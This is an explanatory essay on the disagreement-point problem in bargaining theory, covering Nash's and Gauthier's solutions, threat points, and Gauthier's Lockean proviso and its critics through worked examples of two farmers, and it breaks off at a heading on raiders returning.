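# The baseline problem: where bargaining starts in Gauthier's moral theory and in AI preference aggregation

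## What is a bargaining problem, and why does the starting point matter?

Contractarian theories in moral and political philosophy trace the authority of moral rules to an agreement. According to these theories, people have reason to follow the rules they would accept if they bargained over how to live together. *Morals by Agreement* (1986), by the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, is the best-known attempt to develop this idea in detail. Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people who reason well would agree, through bargaining, on rules that anyone would recognise as moral. He needed a theory of bargaining to do this, and he adapted one from economics, where the subject had taken mathematical form in 1950.

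Any bargaining theory has to state what each party would have if the bargaining failed. This starting point affects the terms people will agree to, sometimes more than anything else in the theory. The parties cannot settle it by bargaining, because without it nobody can say what counts as a gain. Gauthier's critics hold that he used a moral principle to fix his starting point and so assumed part of what he set out to derive. Some AI researchers have since proposed combining many people's preferences into one objective for an AI system by treating the people as bargainers, and they too have to decide what happens if there is no agreement. Both disputes depend on the same simple mathematics.

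### Utility and its missing zero

Bargaining theory describes people by their preferences, which it records as numbers called utilities. A higher number means a more preferred outcome. The numbers also give some information about the strength of preferences, based on choices between gambles. Suppose a woman prefers a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to a bicycle, and is indifferent between having the Buick for certain and tossing a coin for the Cadillac or the bicycle. Then the Buick's utility is exactly halfway between the bicycle's and the Cadillac's. If she would give up the Buick only for at least an 80 per cent chance of the Cadillac, with the bicycle otherwise, the Buick's utility is four fifths of the way from the bicycle's to the Cadillac's.

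The numbers carry no more information than that. The mathematician John Nash observed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the paper that founded the field, that if a function u represents someone's preferences, then au + b represents them equally well for any positive a. Multiplying by a changes the unit and adding b moves the zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. So it makes no sense to say that a person has no utility, or twice as much as yesterday. And if one outcome scores 5 for one person and another outcome scores 5 for someone else, the two outcomes need not matter equally to them.

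Utility scales have no natural zero, so Nash chose one by convention. He singled out the prospect that the two people do not cooperate and assigned it zero for both of them. This is mathematically harmless, but it means the starting point serves two purposes in the theory. It is what the parties fall back on if talks fail, and it is the only point from which the theory can measure a gain.

The missing unit needs a different remedy, a rule whose result doesn't depend on the units. Kıbrıs (2008) gives an example in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the field. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff that the candidate will charge on European goods while it prepares to join. If they fail, the old tariff stays and the candidate does not join. Suppose the tariff t runs from 0 to 1, the candidate's utility is t,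 the Union's is 1 − t, and failure gives both zero. The obvious compromise is t = 1/2. Writing the Union's utility as 2(1 − t) instead doesn't change its preferences, so the tariff should stay at 1/2, and under Nash's rule it does. A rule that equalises the two gains moves it to 2/3. Maximising the sum of the utilities has the same defect. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that a party could shift the result just by rescaling the utility function it declares.

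### Agreements and the disagreement point

A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point. Each agreement is represented by a list of utilities, one for each party. The set normally includes lotteries, so tossing a coin between two agreements counts as another agreement. The disagreement point lists the utility each party gets if they reach no agreement. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for any such problem.

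An agreement requires everyone's consent, whereas any one party can bring about disagreement by refusing, an asymmetry that Kıbrıs stresses. Hence nobody will sign a deal that leaves them below their own disagreement utility, and a party with a comfortable alternative can hold out for more. What the parties really bargain over is the cooperative surplus: what agreement adds to the total they would have at the disagreement point. (A total presupposes a common unit, so the surplus is a single number only where people bargain over something like money or grain, and value each further unit as much as the last.)

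Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, which together are worth 12 to him. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, worth 6 to him. Under Nash's solution, Bill keeps only the box, Jack keeps only the hat, and they trade everything else, which raises Bill to 24 and Jack to 11. The disagreement point, (12, 6), only records who owned what before trading began, and Nash took that ownership as given. He also confined the paper to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so if Bill and Jack fail to cooperate, they simply go home with their own belongings. Without that restriction, they could fail to cooperate in many ways, including by taking each other's belongings.

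### Two rules for choosing an agreement

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For two parties with utilities u1 and u2 and disagreement utilities d1 and d2, the rule is:

maximise (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2)

Multiplying gains looks arbitrary at first sight. Nash arrived at it by laying down conditions that a solution ought to meet and proving that only this rule meets them all:

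- The parties do not settle for an agreement when another would be better for both.
- Changes of unit or zero make no difference.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- If agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway cease to be available, their choice stays where it was.

We can prove this by rescaling the utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No agreement can then have u1 + u2 greater than 2, because the set includes lotteries, and some lottery between such an agreement and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So the set fits inside a larger, symmetrical one whose outer edge is the line u1 + u2 = 2. In the larger set, only (1, 1) satisfies the first and third conditions. The original set also contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition (1, 1) is the answer there too.

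Most of the criticism is of the fourth condition, which game theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gauthier argued against it in *Bargaining and Justice* (1985). One reason to doubt the condition is that a party's best possible deal seems relevant to what she should settle for, even though she was never going to get it.

Gauthier's own rule, minimax relative concession, puts this best hope into the formula. Take all the agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point, and find the one that is best for a given party. Call her utility there b. If her disagreement utility is d and a proposed agreement gives her u, then:

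relative concession = (b − u) / (b − d)

A party who gets her best outcome makes a concession of 0, and a party who gets no more than at the disagreement point makes a concession of 1. Numerator and denominator are both differences in one person's utility, so her choice of zero and unit cancels out, and the rule never has to compare how much two people care. Gauthier's rule is to choose the agreement whose largest relative concession is as small as possible:

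minimise the larger of (b1 − u1) / (b1 − d1) and (b2 − u2) / (b2 − d2)

For two parties, economists already had this rule under another name. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's fourth condition with the requirement that a party not end up with less than before if new agreements become possible and the other party's best outcome stays the same. The resulting solution gives each party the same fraction of the distance from its disagreement utility to the utility of its best outcome.

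The two rules give the same result. A party gets the fraction (u − d) / (b − d) of her possible gain, and her relative concession is 1 minus that fraction. Making the largest concession as small as possible is therefore the same as making the smallest fraction as large as possible. On the frontier, the outer edge of the set, one party can gain only at the other's expense. If one party had the larger fraction, a small move along the frontier in the other's favour would raise the smaller fraction, so the best point is where the two fractions are equal, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

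Nash's rule and Gauthier's can select different outcomes in the same bargaining problem. Suppose the frontier is u2 = 10 − u1²/10 and the disagreement point is (0, 0), so that each party's best outcome is 10. Nash's rule maximises u1 × (10 − u1²/10). The derivative, 10 − 3u1²/10, is zero where u1 is the square root of 100/3, which gives about (5.77, 6.67). Party 1's relative concession is then 0.42 and party 2's is 0.33. Gauthier's rule equalises the relative concessions. Because both best outcomes are 10, the parties must get the same utility, and solving u = 10 − u²/10 gives about (6.18, 6.18), a relative concession of 0.38 each.

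If the disagreement point moves to (4, 0) and the frontier stays the same, party 1's best outcome is still 10. Party 2's falls to 10 − 4²/10 = 8.4, because party 1 now refuses anything below 4. Setting (u1 − 4)/6 equal to u2/8.4 gives about (7.32, 4.65). Kıbrıs mentions a variant that doesn't limit the best outcomes to agreements both parties would accept. In that variant, party 2's best outcome would remain 10, and the result would be about (7.03, 5.05). Nash's rule, from the same disagreement point, gives about (7.26, 4.73).

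So the choice between the two rules changes what each party gets by less than half a unit before the disagreement point shifts, and by less than a tenth of a unit after. The choice of disagreement point changes it by between one and two units, even though the set of possible agreements stays the same. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, treats it as intuitive that a party should get more when its disagreement utility rises and the other's stays fixed, and the change here is in that direction. Gauthier gave up his own rule for Nash's in 1993, but that did not settle where bargaining should start.

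### Two farmers

In a simpler case, the choice of rule doesn't affect the result. Farmer A, working alone, grows 2 units of grain. Farmer B has better land and grows 6. Together they can produce 16 and divide the grain however they like. Each values every further unit as much as the last, so units of grain can serve as utilities, and either can give the other stored grain if necessary. Nash's rule and Gauthier's then both split the cooperative surplus equally. (Nash likewise observed that when bargainers can pay each other in money, each ends with the same profit.) The division therefore depends only on the disagreement point, and the table applies the equal split to four candidates for that point.

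| Starting point | Disagreement point (A, B) | Cooperative surplus | Each farmer's gain | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | (2, 6) | 8 | 4 | (6, 10) |
| Raiding | (4, 2) | 10 | 5 | (9, 7) |
| Mutual threats | (0, −4) | 20 | 10 | (10, 6) |
| Equal start | (0, 0) | 16 | 8 | (8, 8) |

The no-interaction baseline gives each farmer what they would have if the other were absent. In the raiding row, A is the better thief, so she ends up with 4 units and B with 2, and the fighting destroys the other 2 units they grew. In the mutual threats row, each farmer prepares to do whatever would most improve their bargaining position. If both carried out their threats, A would lose her whole crop, and B would lose his crop and 4 units of stored grain. An equal start ignores what either farmer would have alone and measures both farmers' gains from zero.

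In all four rows, Farmer A receives her disagreement utility plus half the surplus, dA + (16 − dA − dB)/2, which simplifies to 8 + (dA − dB)/2. Her share depends only on the difference between the two disagreement utilities, not on their levels, so an equal start at (3, 3) would also give (8, 8).

This is why A can gain by threatening B. A threat that would lower A's fallback by 1 unit and B's by 3 widens the gap by 2 and brings A one more unit of grain, provided that B believes the threat and A never has to carry it out. Under the mutual threats, A's fallback is 4 units lower than under the raid and B's is 6 lower, so A gets 10 units instead of 9. Game theorists call the disagreement point that results when each party reasons this way the threat point. In every row of the table, the farmers cooperate and harvest the full 16 units, so nobody raids anyone and no crop burns, but B still gets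 4 units less in the third row than in the first because the disagreement point is different.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. The parties first choose what they will do if talks fail, considering how their choices will affect the final terms. The product rule then applies to the disagreement point that these choices produce. This may well be an accurate prediction of how hard bargainers behave. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, treated the status quo before any threats as separate from the threat point and let the final allocation depend on both. They had to drop Nash's symmetry condition, and they obtained a class of solutions rather than a single formula. Applying this approach to the farmers would mean mixing the first row with the third, and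 someone would still have to choose how much weight to give each.

Some economists think that splitting the surplus equally understates the effect of power. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of ten euros. Going to court would cost seven, and the sibling with the more influential lawyer would expect to get two of the remaining three. From a disagreement point of (2, 1), both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give (5.5, 4.5). Esteban and Sákovics object that the siblings' unequal power affects the disagreement point but not the division of the surplus. If the siblings fought over the other seven euros, the stronger one would again expect twice as much as the weaker. Repeating this argument for whatever is left each time leads to a division of about 6.67 and 3.33.

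The standard theory doesn't help in choosing between the rows of the farmers' table. It treats two negotiations as the same bargaining problem if they have the same possible agreements and the same disagreement point, however else they differ. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. For example, if A would have 4 units and B would have 2 without an agreement, the theory gives (9, 7) whether A would get her 4 units from better soil or from theft.

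Choosing the outcome with the largest sum of utilities makes no use of the disagreement point, but it can leave a party worse off than if there had been no agreement, and that party would refuse. For the two farmers, this rule cannot pick a division, since every division of 16 units adds up to 16. An equal start also requires a judgment about the farmers' claims. Utility has no natural zero, so they can start equal only in something like grain, and treating them as equal in grain amounts to deciding that B's better harvest gives him no claim to a larger share.

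Gauthier calls his starting point the initial bargaining position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For these farmers it is the first row, because he excludes whatever a party gains by making the other worse off. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* takes from John Rawls two objections to using Nash's theory as a model of the social contract, which are that threat advantage influences the result and that there are too many bargaining solutions to choose from. To address the first, the paper proposes that the parties select their disagreement points, as rights, under a moral rule that combines Kantian duty with utilitarian altruism. This removes the threats, but the moral rule has to be in place before the bargaining starts.

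With the same two farmers and the same harvest, one rule yields four distributions, in which A's share ranges from 6 units to 10. The baseline problem is a dilemma about how to choose among them. If a theory doesn't constrain the disagreement point, the bargain rewards whoever can make the more damaging threat. But a constraint, such as excluding raids and threats, looks like part of the morality that the theorist hoped to derive from the bargain.

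## What did Gauthier try to derive, and what does his proviso require?

Gauthier wrote *Morals by Agreement* to answer someone who has no moral motives. She reasons well about how to get what she wants, and asks why she should ever hold back for the sake of others. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, gave this question to a character he called the Fool, who grants that breaking a covenant is unjust but wonders whether it may still be reasonable when it benefits him. Hobbes gave a political answer, which was that people need a sovereign strong enough to enforce their covenants. According to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), Gauthier wanted a moral answer instead. He thought people could learn to keep their agreements without a sovereign, just by reasoning about their own interests.

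### Non-moral premises

Gauthier's derivation works only if its premises contain no morality. Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, quotes his claim that morality can be generated as "a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice". In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), Gauthier gives the example of taking the largest piece from a plate of cake, after which someone complains that it isn't fair. He rejects the suggestion that deep down he really prefers to consider the others, and also the suggestion that reason requires him to give their preferences the same weight as his own. If "real" preferences are moral ones, the theory starts from morality, and he had found a hidden moral appeal in every defence of the claim about reason. He assumes only that people act to satisfy their own preferences as fully as they can.

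Gauthier also limited what he hoped to derive. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, quotes him as defending a conception of morality as a set of rational and impartial constraints on the pursuit of self-interest, rather than any particular moral code.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which revived the idea of a social contract, the American philosopher John Rawls called the theory of justice a part of the theory of rational choice. Gauthier agreed with that but not with how Rawls carried it out. Rawls's parties choose principles behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their own talents, wealth or position, so none of them can design the rules to suit herself. Like Rawls's parties, Gauthier's bargainers take no interest in one another's interests, a condition he calls mutual unconcern, but they know their own circumstances and have to agree on terms knowing who is strong and who is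 weak.

Rawls also saw no point in asking how well each person would do outside society. Gauthier has to ask this, because his bargainers divide only what cooperation adds. Later in his book, Gauthier does introduce a chooser who doesn't know which member of society she is, but Lehning explains that she serves as a check. Gauthier wants to show that an impartial chooser would pick the same principles as bargainers who know who they are.

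### From the market to the bargain

Gauthier's argument begins with the perfectly competitive market of economic theory, which he describes in *No Need for Morality* (1982). Individuals own all the goods and means of production, and each uses what she owns as she pleases. Nobody shares the goods that another person consumes, and nobody cares how her trading partners fare. There are no externalities, which are effects of production, exchange or consumption on people who have not willingly taken part. The market settles into an equilibrium, where nobody can do better given what the others are doing. Economists have proved that this equilibrium is also optimal, meaning that nobody could do better unless somebody else did worse. Gauthier concludes that a moral constraint would have nothing to correct here, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he calls the perfect market "a morally free zone".

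Real markets have externalities. If some shipowners build a lighthouse, others can steer by it without paying, and Gauthier calls these others free-riders. He calls a factory owner who saves money by releasing waste gases into the air a parasite, because she shifts part of the burden of disposing of her waste onto other people. The proviso is mainly a rule against behaviour like hers, which leaves others worse off in a way that free-riding does not.

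Even a perfect market starts from whatever people already own, and different initial holdings lead to different results, all of them optimal. Gauthier accepts that market arrangements are fair only if they result from fair initial conditions, so he needs an account of the starting point that precedes any bargaining.

Where the market fails, people can gain by making an agreement, but each may gain more by breaking it. Suppose Farmer A grows 2 units of grain alone and Farmer B grows 6. They agree to farm together, with A taking 6 units and B taking 10. Each could then secretly work less than agreed. The table shows how much grain each would get, with A's amount first.

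| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | (6, 10) | (1, 12) |
| A cheats | (8, 5) | (2, 6) |

Whatever B does, A does better by cheating. She gets 8 instead of 6 if B doesn't cheat, and 2 instead of 1 if B does. The same is true of B. If both reason like this, A gets 2 and B gets 6, although they could have had 6 and 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

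Gauthier's solution is to change how people make such choices. A straightforward maximiser picks whatever act is best for her each time. A constrained maximiser is disposed to keep fair and beneficial agreements with others who share that disposition, even when cheating would be better for her. She refuses to cooperate with people she expects to cheat, so she isn't a dupe. The disposition can benefit her because others will make agreements with her that they would not make with a known cheat.

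How much a person benefits from being a constrained maximiser depends on how well people can judge one another's dispositions. Suppose A meets partners with B's land, half of them constrained maximisers and half cheats. If A is a constrained maximiser, she and others like her recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and otherwise do no business. Cheats deceive constrained maximisers 20 per cent of the time. As a constrained maximiser, A then averages 5.2 units with partners like herself and 1.8 with cheats, or 3.5 overall. As a cheat, she would average 3.2 with constrained maximisers and 2 with other cheats, or 2.6 overall. If cheats could deceive constrained maximisers half the time, A would do better as a cheat, averaging 3.5 overall rather than 3.35. Gauthier's answer to the Fool therefore relies on facts about human psychology as well as on logic.

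Uzan-Milofsky doubts that such a calculation could hold people to an agreement when their interests conflict with it. She also argues that Gauthier's notion of a fully rational person, who pursues mutual advantage, already contains the impartiality he wanted to derive.

A constrained maximiser still needs to know which agreement to make. Gauthier's answer is minimax relative concession, the rule that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. He argued in 1979 that there will be no agreement unless somebody concedes at least that much, and that nobody needs to concede more. He reasoned that since the bargainers are equally rational, a concession that is reasonable for one is reasonable for all, so they settle there. He also thinks the result is fair, because nobody's gain requires someone else to accept a smaller proportion of her possible gain than somebody must accept for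 there to be any agreement.

But the rule measures concessions from a baseline, and Lehning quotes Gauthier's warning that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". The last part of the theory has to provide that position.

### The Purple People and the Green People

In 1979, Gauthier did not yet have a constraint on the baseline, and he used an invented planet to show what followed from its absence. The planet has two large islands separated by stormy seas. The Purple People have built an ideally just society on one island, while the Green People have squandered their resources on the other and are close to collapse. Only the Purples have ships, and they could wipe out the Greens without serious risk of retaliation.

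The Purples disagree about what to do. The utilitarians want to give up their comfortable life to rescue the Greens. Others propose trading with the Greens and measuring each side's gains from its present situation. A third group wants to avoid all contact because it expects continuing inequality to cause too much strain. The Hobbists point out that the baseline is what would happen without an agreement. Without one, the Purples do best by killing the Greens and taking their island, so they have nothing to bargain about.

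Gauthier thought that killing the Greens would be wrong even if no Purple cared about them, but he could not derive this from his theory. He admitted that he would need something like the philosopher Robert Nozick's "Lockean proviso" to constrain the baseline. He called such a constraint a matter of acquisitive justice, which belonged to "speculative enquiry" and not to what he had established by rational choice. So by his own account in 1979, bargaining theory alone did not supply the proviso. In Chapter VII of *Morals by Agreement*, he tries to supply it by arguing that rational people would accept it as a condition of cooperating.

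### The baselines of Buchanan and Harsanyi

The chapter first considers two baselines that leave coercion in place. The American economist James Buchanan had proposed starting from whatever distribution results when people do not cooperate. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) describes Buchanan's model, in which two people live in a world with one scarce good that falls from the sky in fixed amounts on each of them. Each can spend effort on taking the other's share and on defending her own. Eventually neither can gain by changing how much effort she spends on taking or defending, and Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. Both would then benefit from a pact to stop fighting, and its terms reflect how well each was doing in the fight.

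The two farmers show what Gauthier disliked about this. Suppose they start from the raiding outcome of (4, 2) and negotiate only over ending the raids. Peace saves the 2 units the fighting destroyed, and splitting them equally gives A 5 and B 3. But A grows only 2 units herself, so B would have to give her half of his harvest every year in return for not being raided.

Gauthier argues that B would be irrational to comply. Under such a pact, the predator keeps benefiting from predation after he has stopped it, and others learn that they can gain by using force before negotiating. Only the prospect of renewed raids could keep B complying, and Gauthier calls this threat unreal because a return to the natural distribution benefits nobody.

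That is true if we compare the raids with the pact, since both farmers prefer (5, 3) to (4, 2). It is less clear if B stops paying. A then has only the 2 units she grows, and raiding would bring her 4, so she has good reason to raid again. Torek notices a related difficulty. In Gauthier's own bargaining theory, people make concessions partly because they fear ending up with no agreement, and this looks like the same threat that he dismisses when Buchanan appeals to it.

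The other baseline is the threat point. Gauthier attributes it to John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, and Torek attributes it to Nash. In Buchanan's world, people prey on each other because they gain from it even when nobody is negotiating. At the threat point, they also do things that make sense only as a way to get better terms. Gauthier rejects this baseline for essentially the same reason he rejects Buchanan's. Once the parties have agreed, nobody has a reason to carry out the threat, and a rational person would not keep making concessions to prevent it.

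### What the proviso forbids

In place of these baselines, Gauthier requires that nobody come to the bargain with gains made by taking advantage of others. His first formulation of this rule forbids making others worse off, except where necessary to avoid making oneself worse off. The second, which Lehning treats as central, "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". The initial bargaining position is what people have when all their dealings before the bargain comply with this rule.

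The words "better" and "worse" need a point of comparison, and Gauthier uses absence. I worsen your situation if you end up with less than you could have expected had I not been there. I better mine through interaction with you if I end up with more than I would have had without you. If x is something that A does, it violates the proviso with respect to B when both of these hold:

uB(x) < uB(A absent)

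uA(x) > uA(B absent)

Each line compares two utilities of the same person, so nobody has to decide whether A's gain matters more than B's loss.

The test separates harming people from failing to help them. Gauthier imagines several Robinson Crusoes, each alone on his own island. An energetic Crusoe prospers and a lazy one barely gets by. Even if the energetic one could send supplies and doesn't, the lazy one has exactly what he would have had if nobody else existed. The proviso therefore requires nothing of the energetic one, and Gauthier says the outcome could not be unjustified, however unequal.

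Some acts that plainly harm people also pass the test. Suppose you and I fish on the same river, and you live upstream. You dump waste in the water and kill many of my fish. I am worse off than I would be without you, but you would have dumped the waste even if I did not exist, and you gain nothing from my being there. As long as we have no other dealings, Gauthier accepts that you have not violated the proviso, because he meant it to forbid taking advantage of people, and you have not taken advantage of me.

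Torek reports that, under the exception for avoiding one's own losses, someone who can't avoid harming either herself or others must still choose the way of protecting herself that harms others least. But Hubin and Lambeth (1988) object in *Providing for Rights* that she may impose a huge loss on someone else to escape a tiny one. They think an adequate proviso would require some proportion between the two losses. Gauthier could not easily add this requirement, because it would involve comparing one person's utility with another's, which his theory avoids.

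Hubin and Lambeth also question whether absence is the right comparison. Suppose an area has two slave owners, and the slaves of the less cruel one would belong to the other if he were not there. They are better off than they would be in his absence, so by Gauthier's test he does not worsen their situation. One solution is to assume that everyone else would obey the proviso, so that the slaves would be free in his absence. Hubin and Lambeth suggest reading the proviso as a rule for a world of full compliance, but they do so to handle other cases, such as punishing wrongdoers. It is also unclear how long an absence to imagine. If a father's absence means that he never existed, his children would not exist either, and he could treat them very badly before they were worse off than that. If it means being away for a moment, the winner of an ordinary competition over an object might violate the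 proviso, since the loser would otherwise have got it.

The proviso is named after the English philosopher John Locke, whose purpose was narrower. In the late seventeenth century, he argued that people own their bodies and their labour, and that they come to own unowned land by mixing their labour with it, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), took the point of this condition to be that the acquisition should leave nobody else worse off. For both of them, the proviso limits how people acquire things, and other moral rules already protect people from attack. Gauthier's version is weaker in that it allows people to harm others to avoid losses of their own, but it applies to everything people do to one another before they cooperate. Even the right to one's own body is supposed to follow from it.

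### From the proviso to rights

Gauthier derives rights by asking what the proviso permits a person to do and what it forbids others to do. If I may use something and you may not, I have an exclusive right to it.

Gauthier starts with people's bodies and their physical and mental powers. In your absence I could still use my own strength, but I could not use yours. So when I use my own strength in your presence, I gain nothing from you. If I use your strength, I gain something I would not have had without you, and I interfere with your own use of it, which leaves you worse off than if I were absent. The proviso therefore gives each of us the exclusive use of our own powers. In the 1982 paper, he had already defined a person's basic endowment as whatever she can use and nobody else can use in her absence. He considered the awkward case of organ transplants. You could use my liver if surgeons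 put it into your body, but you would have to take it from me first, which requires my presence.

This argument assumes that using someone's powers interferes with her own use of them. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a doctor with a drug that puts people into a trance for eight hours and leaves them so refreshed that they need no sleep. He makes them work in his laboratory all night, and they never find out. Their lives seem to go no worse than they would without him. Gauthier could reply that people prefer not to be used like this, and that utility measures how far their preferences are satisfied, even if they never find out.

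But if every preference counts, the proviso forbids too much. Hubin and Lambeth describe two farmers in a valley who each want most to be the better farmer, and would rather be alone than be outdone. When the better one does his best, he is happier and his neighbour less happy than each would be alone, so he violates the proviso simply by farming well. Gauthier avoids this result by applying the proviso only under mutual unconcern, when nobody minds how anyone else is doing. Hubin and Lambeth reply that many real people do mind, and they doubt that a bargain among unconcerned people could justify its terms to people who care how others are doing.

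Rights over the effects of one's labour come next. Suppose I cultivate a plot in the state of nature, before people have any agreement. I don't better myself through interaction with anyone, even if somebody else would otherwise have farmed the same land. Anyone who seizes my crop benefits from my work and deprives me of something I would have had in her absence. But she doesn't violate the proviso if she makes up for my loss. Gauthier calls this full compensation, and it can be much less than a market price. If the crop is worth 5 units to me, counting my effort and what I planned to do with it, she owes me 5. If I owned the crop and it was worth 9 to her, I could refuse to sell it for less than 8.

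Your pollution reduces my catch, so when we fishers begin to trade, I want to buy more of the fish you catch upstream. You now benefit from my presence, while I am worse off because of yours, so the dumping that was permissible before violates the proviso unless you compensate me. People in a market must therefore compensate one another for all the costs they impose.

Exclusive ownership of land is the most ambitious right in the series. Several families share an island, and Eve, the head of one of them, wants part of it for her family alone. Gauthier asks whether her claim would better her situation by worsening that of the others, and then whether anyone who interfered with it would better his own situation in the same way. Eve can gain without harming the others because secure possession lets her plan and farm the land intensively, so she needs less of it. If ten families share 100 hectares,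 for example, and Eve fences off 8, the other nine have 92 hectares, or slightly over 10 each. They may also trade with her for what she grows. Someone who tried to restore common use would destroy these benefits, and someone who took the field for himself would gain at Eve's expense. Gauthier concludes that both would violate the proviso and that Eve has a right to her field.

People therefore come to the bargain already holding rights to their persons, the fruits of their labour, and property they acquired without taking advantage of anyone. Gauthier admits that his book's title may mislead on this point, and he writes, in a sentence Lehning quotes, that rights "provide the starting point for, and not the outcome of, agreement".

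### Does the proviso give anyone property?

Torek accepts the proviso for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to property. He thinks it leaves people with wide liberties to use land and goods but few rights against interference.

Torek's objection to Eve's claim depends on what "exclusive use" means. If it means that the other families have a duty to keep out, then Gauthier is asking whether the existence of a moral duty violates the proviso, and only actions can violate it. Or it might mean that the others do in fact keep out, perhaps because they hope to trade with Eve later. Eve then does nothing wrong, but neither does a neighbour who ignores her fence. Torek names this neighbour Proudhon, presumably after the French anarchist who declared that property is theft. Proudhon takes some of Eve's crop and compensates her fully for her work and her plans, so she is no worse off than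 she would be without him. Other islanders may lose if Eve's methods become less profitable, but they are not the source of his gain, so he does not take advantage of them.

Gauthier might respond by changing the point of comparison. He judges Eve's own claim by whether the others do worse than they did under common use, not worse than they would in her absence. By the same standard, however, Proudhon only returns people to where they started when he restores common use. They are worse off only compared with their situation once Eve had her field, and Gauthier still has to show that anyone must respect that situation. Eve is left with a claim to full compensation, which is much less than ownership.

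Sometimes I have no claim even to compensation. When I cultivate a good plot, someone else may be left with a poorer one. If she then takes enough of my crop to make up the difference, she has only as much as she would have had if I did not exist. She has not bettered herself through interaction with me, so she owes me nothing.

In the farmers' example, the no-interaction baseline of (2, 6) assumed that A would stay on her own land even if B were absent. Suppose instead that she would have farmed his better land and grown 5 units there. By Torek's reasoning, she may now take 3 units from B's harvest, which leaves her with 5 and him with 3. B may defend his harvest or take the 3 units back, since he too would end up with no more than he would have had in her absence. The proviso does not settle which of them keeps the grain. If B can hold on to it, they bargain from (2, 6) and reach (6, 10).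 If A can take it and keep it, they bargain from (5, 3) and reach (9, 7), the same division that raiding produced.

Torek doesn't work out how his objection would change the bargain, and he notes that Gauthier could still apply the rest of his theory to whatever initial position the proviso really supports. But he does say that people would be morally free to compete for natural resources and would have only prudential reasons to stop. For anything that depends on scarce land or minerals, this comes close to Buchanan's natural distribution. The objection applies even in Buchanan's own model. If a portion of the good falls on your head, then without you there it would have landed on the ground, where I could have picked it up. So I don't better myself through you by taking it, and the proviso does not reserve it for you.

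To rule out A's taking the grain, Gauthier could compare how she does when she takes it with how she would do if she left B's harvest alone. She gains by that measure. But the upstream fisher also gains by dumping waste in the river instead of getting rid of it some other way, and Gauthier says that the fisher does not violate the proviso. If he used this comparison for the grain, he would have to give up his verdict about the river.

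Taken literally, the test also fails to protect the Greens from the Hobbist plan, even though Gauthier had said he needed a proviso for this case. If the Greens had never existed, the Purples could have sailed to an empty island with all its resources intact. Killing the Greens and taking what is left would make the Purples no better off than that.

Torek considers how a defender of property might repair the argument by counting any interference with someone's ongoing use of land or goods as aggression, and forbidding aggression. But to protect property as we know it, "use" would have to cover fallow land and goods the owner is keeping to sell. He argues that the rules of property would then be part of the principle they were supposed to follow from.

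## Would purely self-interested people accept the proviso?

Even if the proviso did protect property, Gauthier would still have to explain why anyone should obey it. He is trying to persuade someone with no moral motives, who doesn't care that raiding is unfair. So he has to show that she would do worse by bringing stolen grain to the bargain than by bringing only her own.

His argument is about which bargains people keep. A blog post on the book, *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), quotes his answer to someone who seizes the products of another person's labour and then proposes a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." The argument has four steps:

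1. A bargain is worth making only if the parties can expect one another to keep it.
2. People who are willing to keep bargains struck under coercion give others a reason to coerce them.
3. Rational people therefore keep a bargain only if its starting point is free of coercion.
4. So anyone who wants willing partners must respect the proviso before the bargaining starts.

None of these steps appeals to fairness. Critics also object that the proviso's content is moral, but that is a separate question from whether self-interested people would have reason to accept it.

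### The freed slaves

Gauthier illustrates the argument with a story about masters and slaves. The masters live on what the slaves produce, but coercing them takes a lot of resources, and the slaves suffer under it. Both groups would gain if the masters gave up the coercion and the slaves went on serving, so they agree to do so. But once the coercion has ended, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving, so they stop.

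Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, quotes the principle behind this. Gauthier calls a transfer unproductive if it creates no new goods and is not part of an exchange. He thinks it would be irrational to dispose oneself to make such transfers voluntarily, because each one is "a utility cost for which no benefit is received".

This goes beyond what Gauthier said in 1979 about keeping agreements. He argued then that if it is rational to make an agreement, it is also rational to keep it, since people can gain from agreements only if they can expect one another to keep them. By that reasoning, the former slaves should go on serving, because they too preferred the agreement to slavery. His 1986 argument requires that there be some agreements a rational person would accept and then break. In the second step, he has to explain why coerced agreements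 are among them.

Farmer B is in much the same position as the slaves if he agrees to give A half his harvest, 3 units a year, in return for an end to A's raids. Once the raids stop, all he gets in return is what he would have had if A did not exist, so Gauthier expects him to stop handing over the 3 units.

### When the raider can come back

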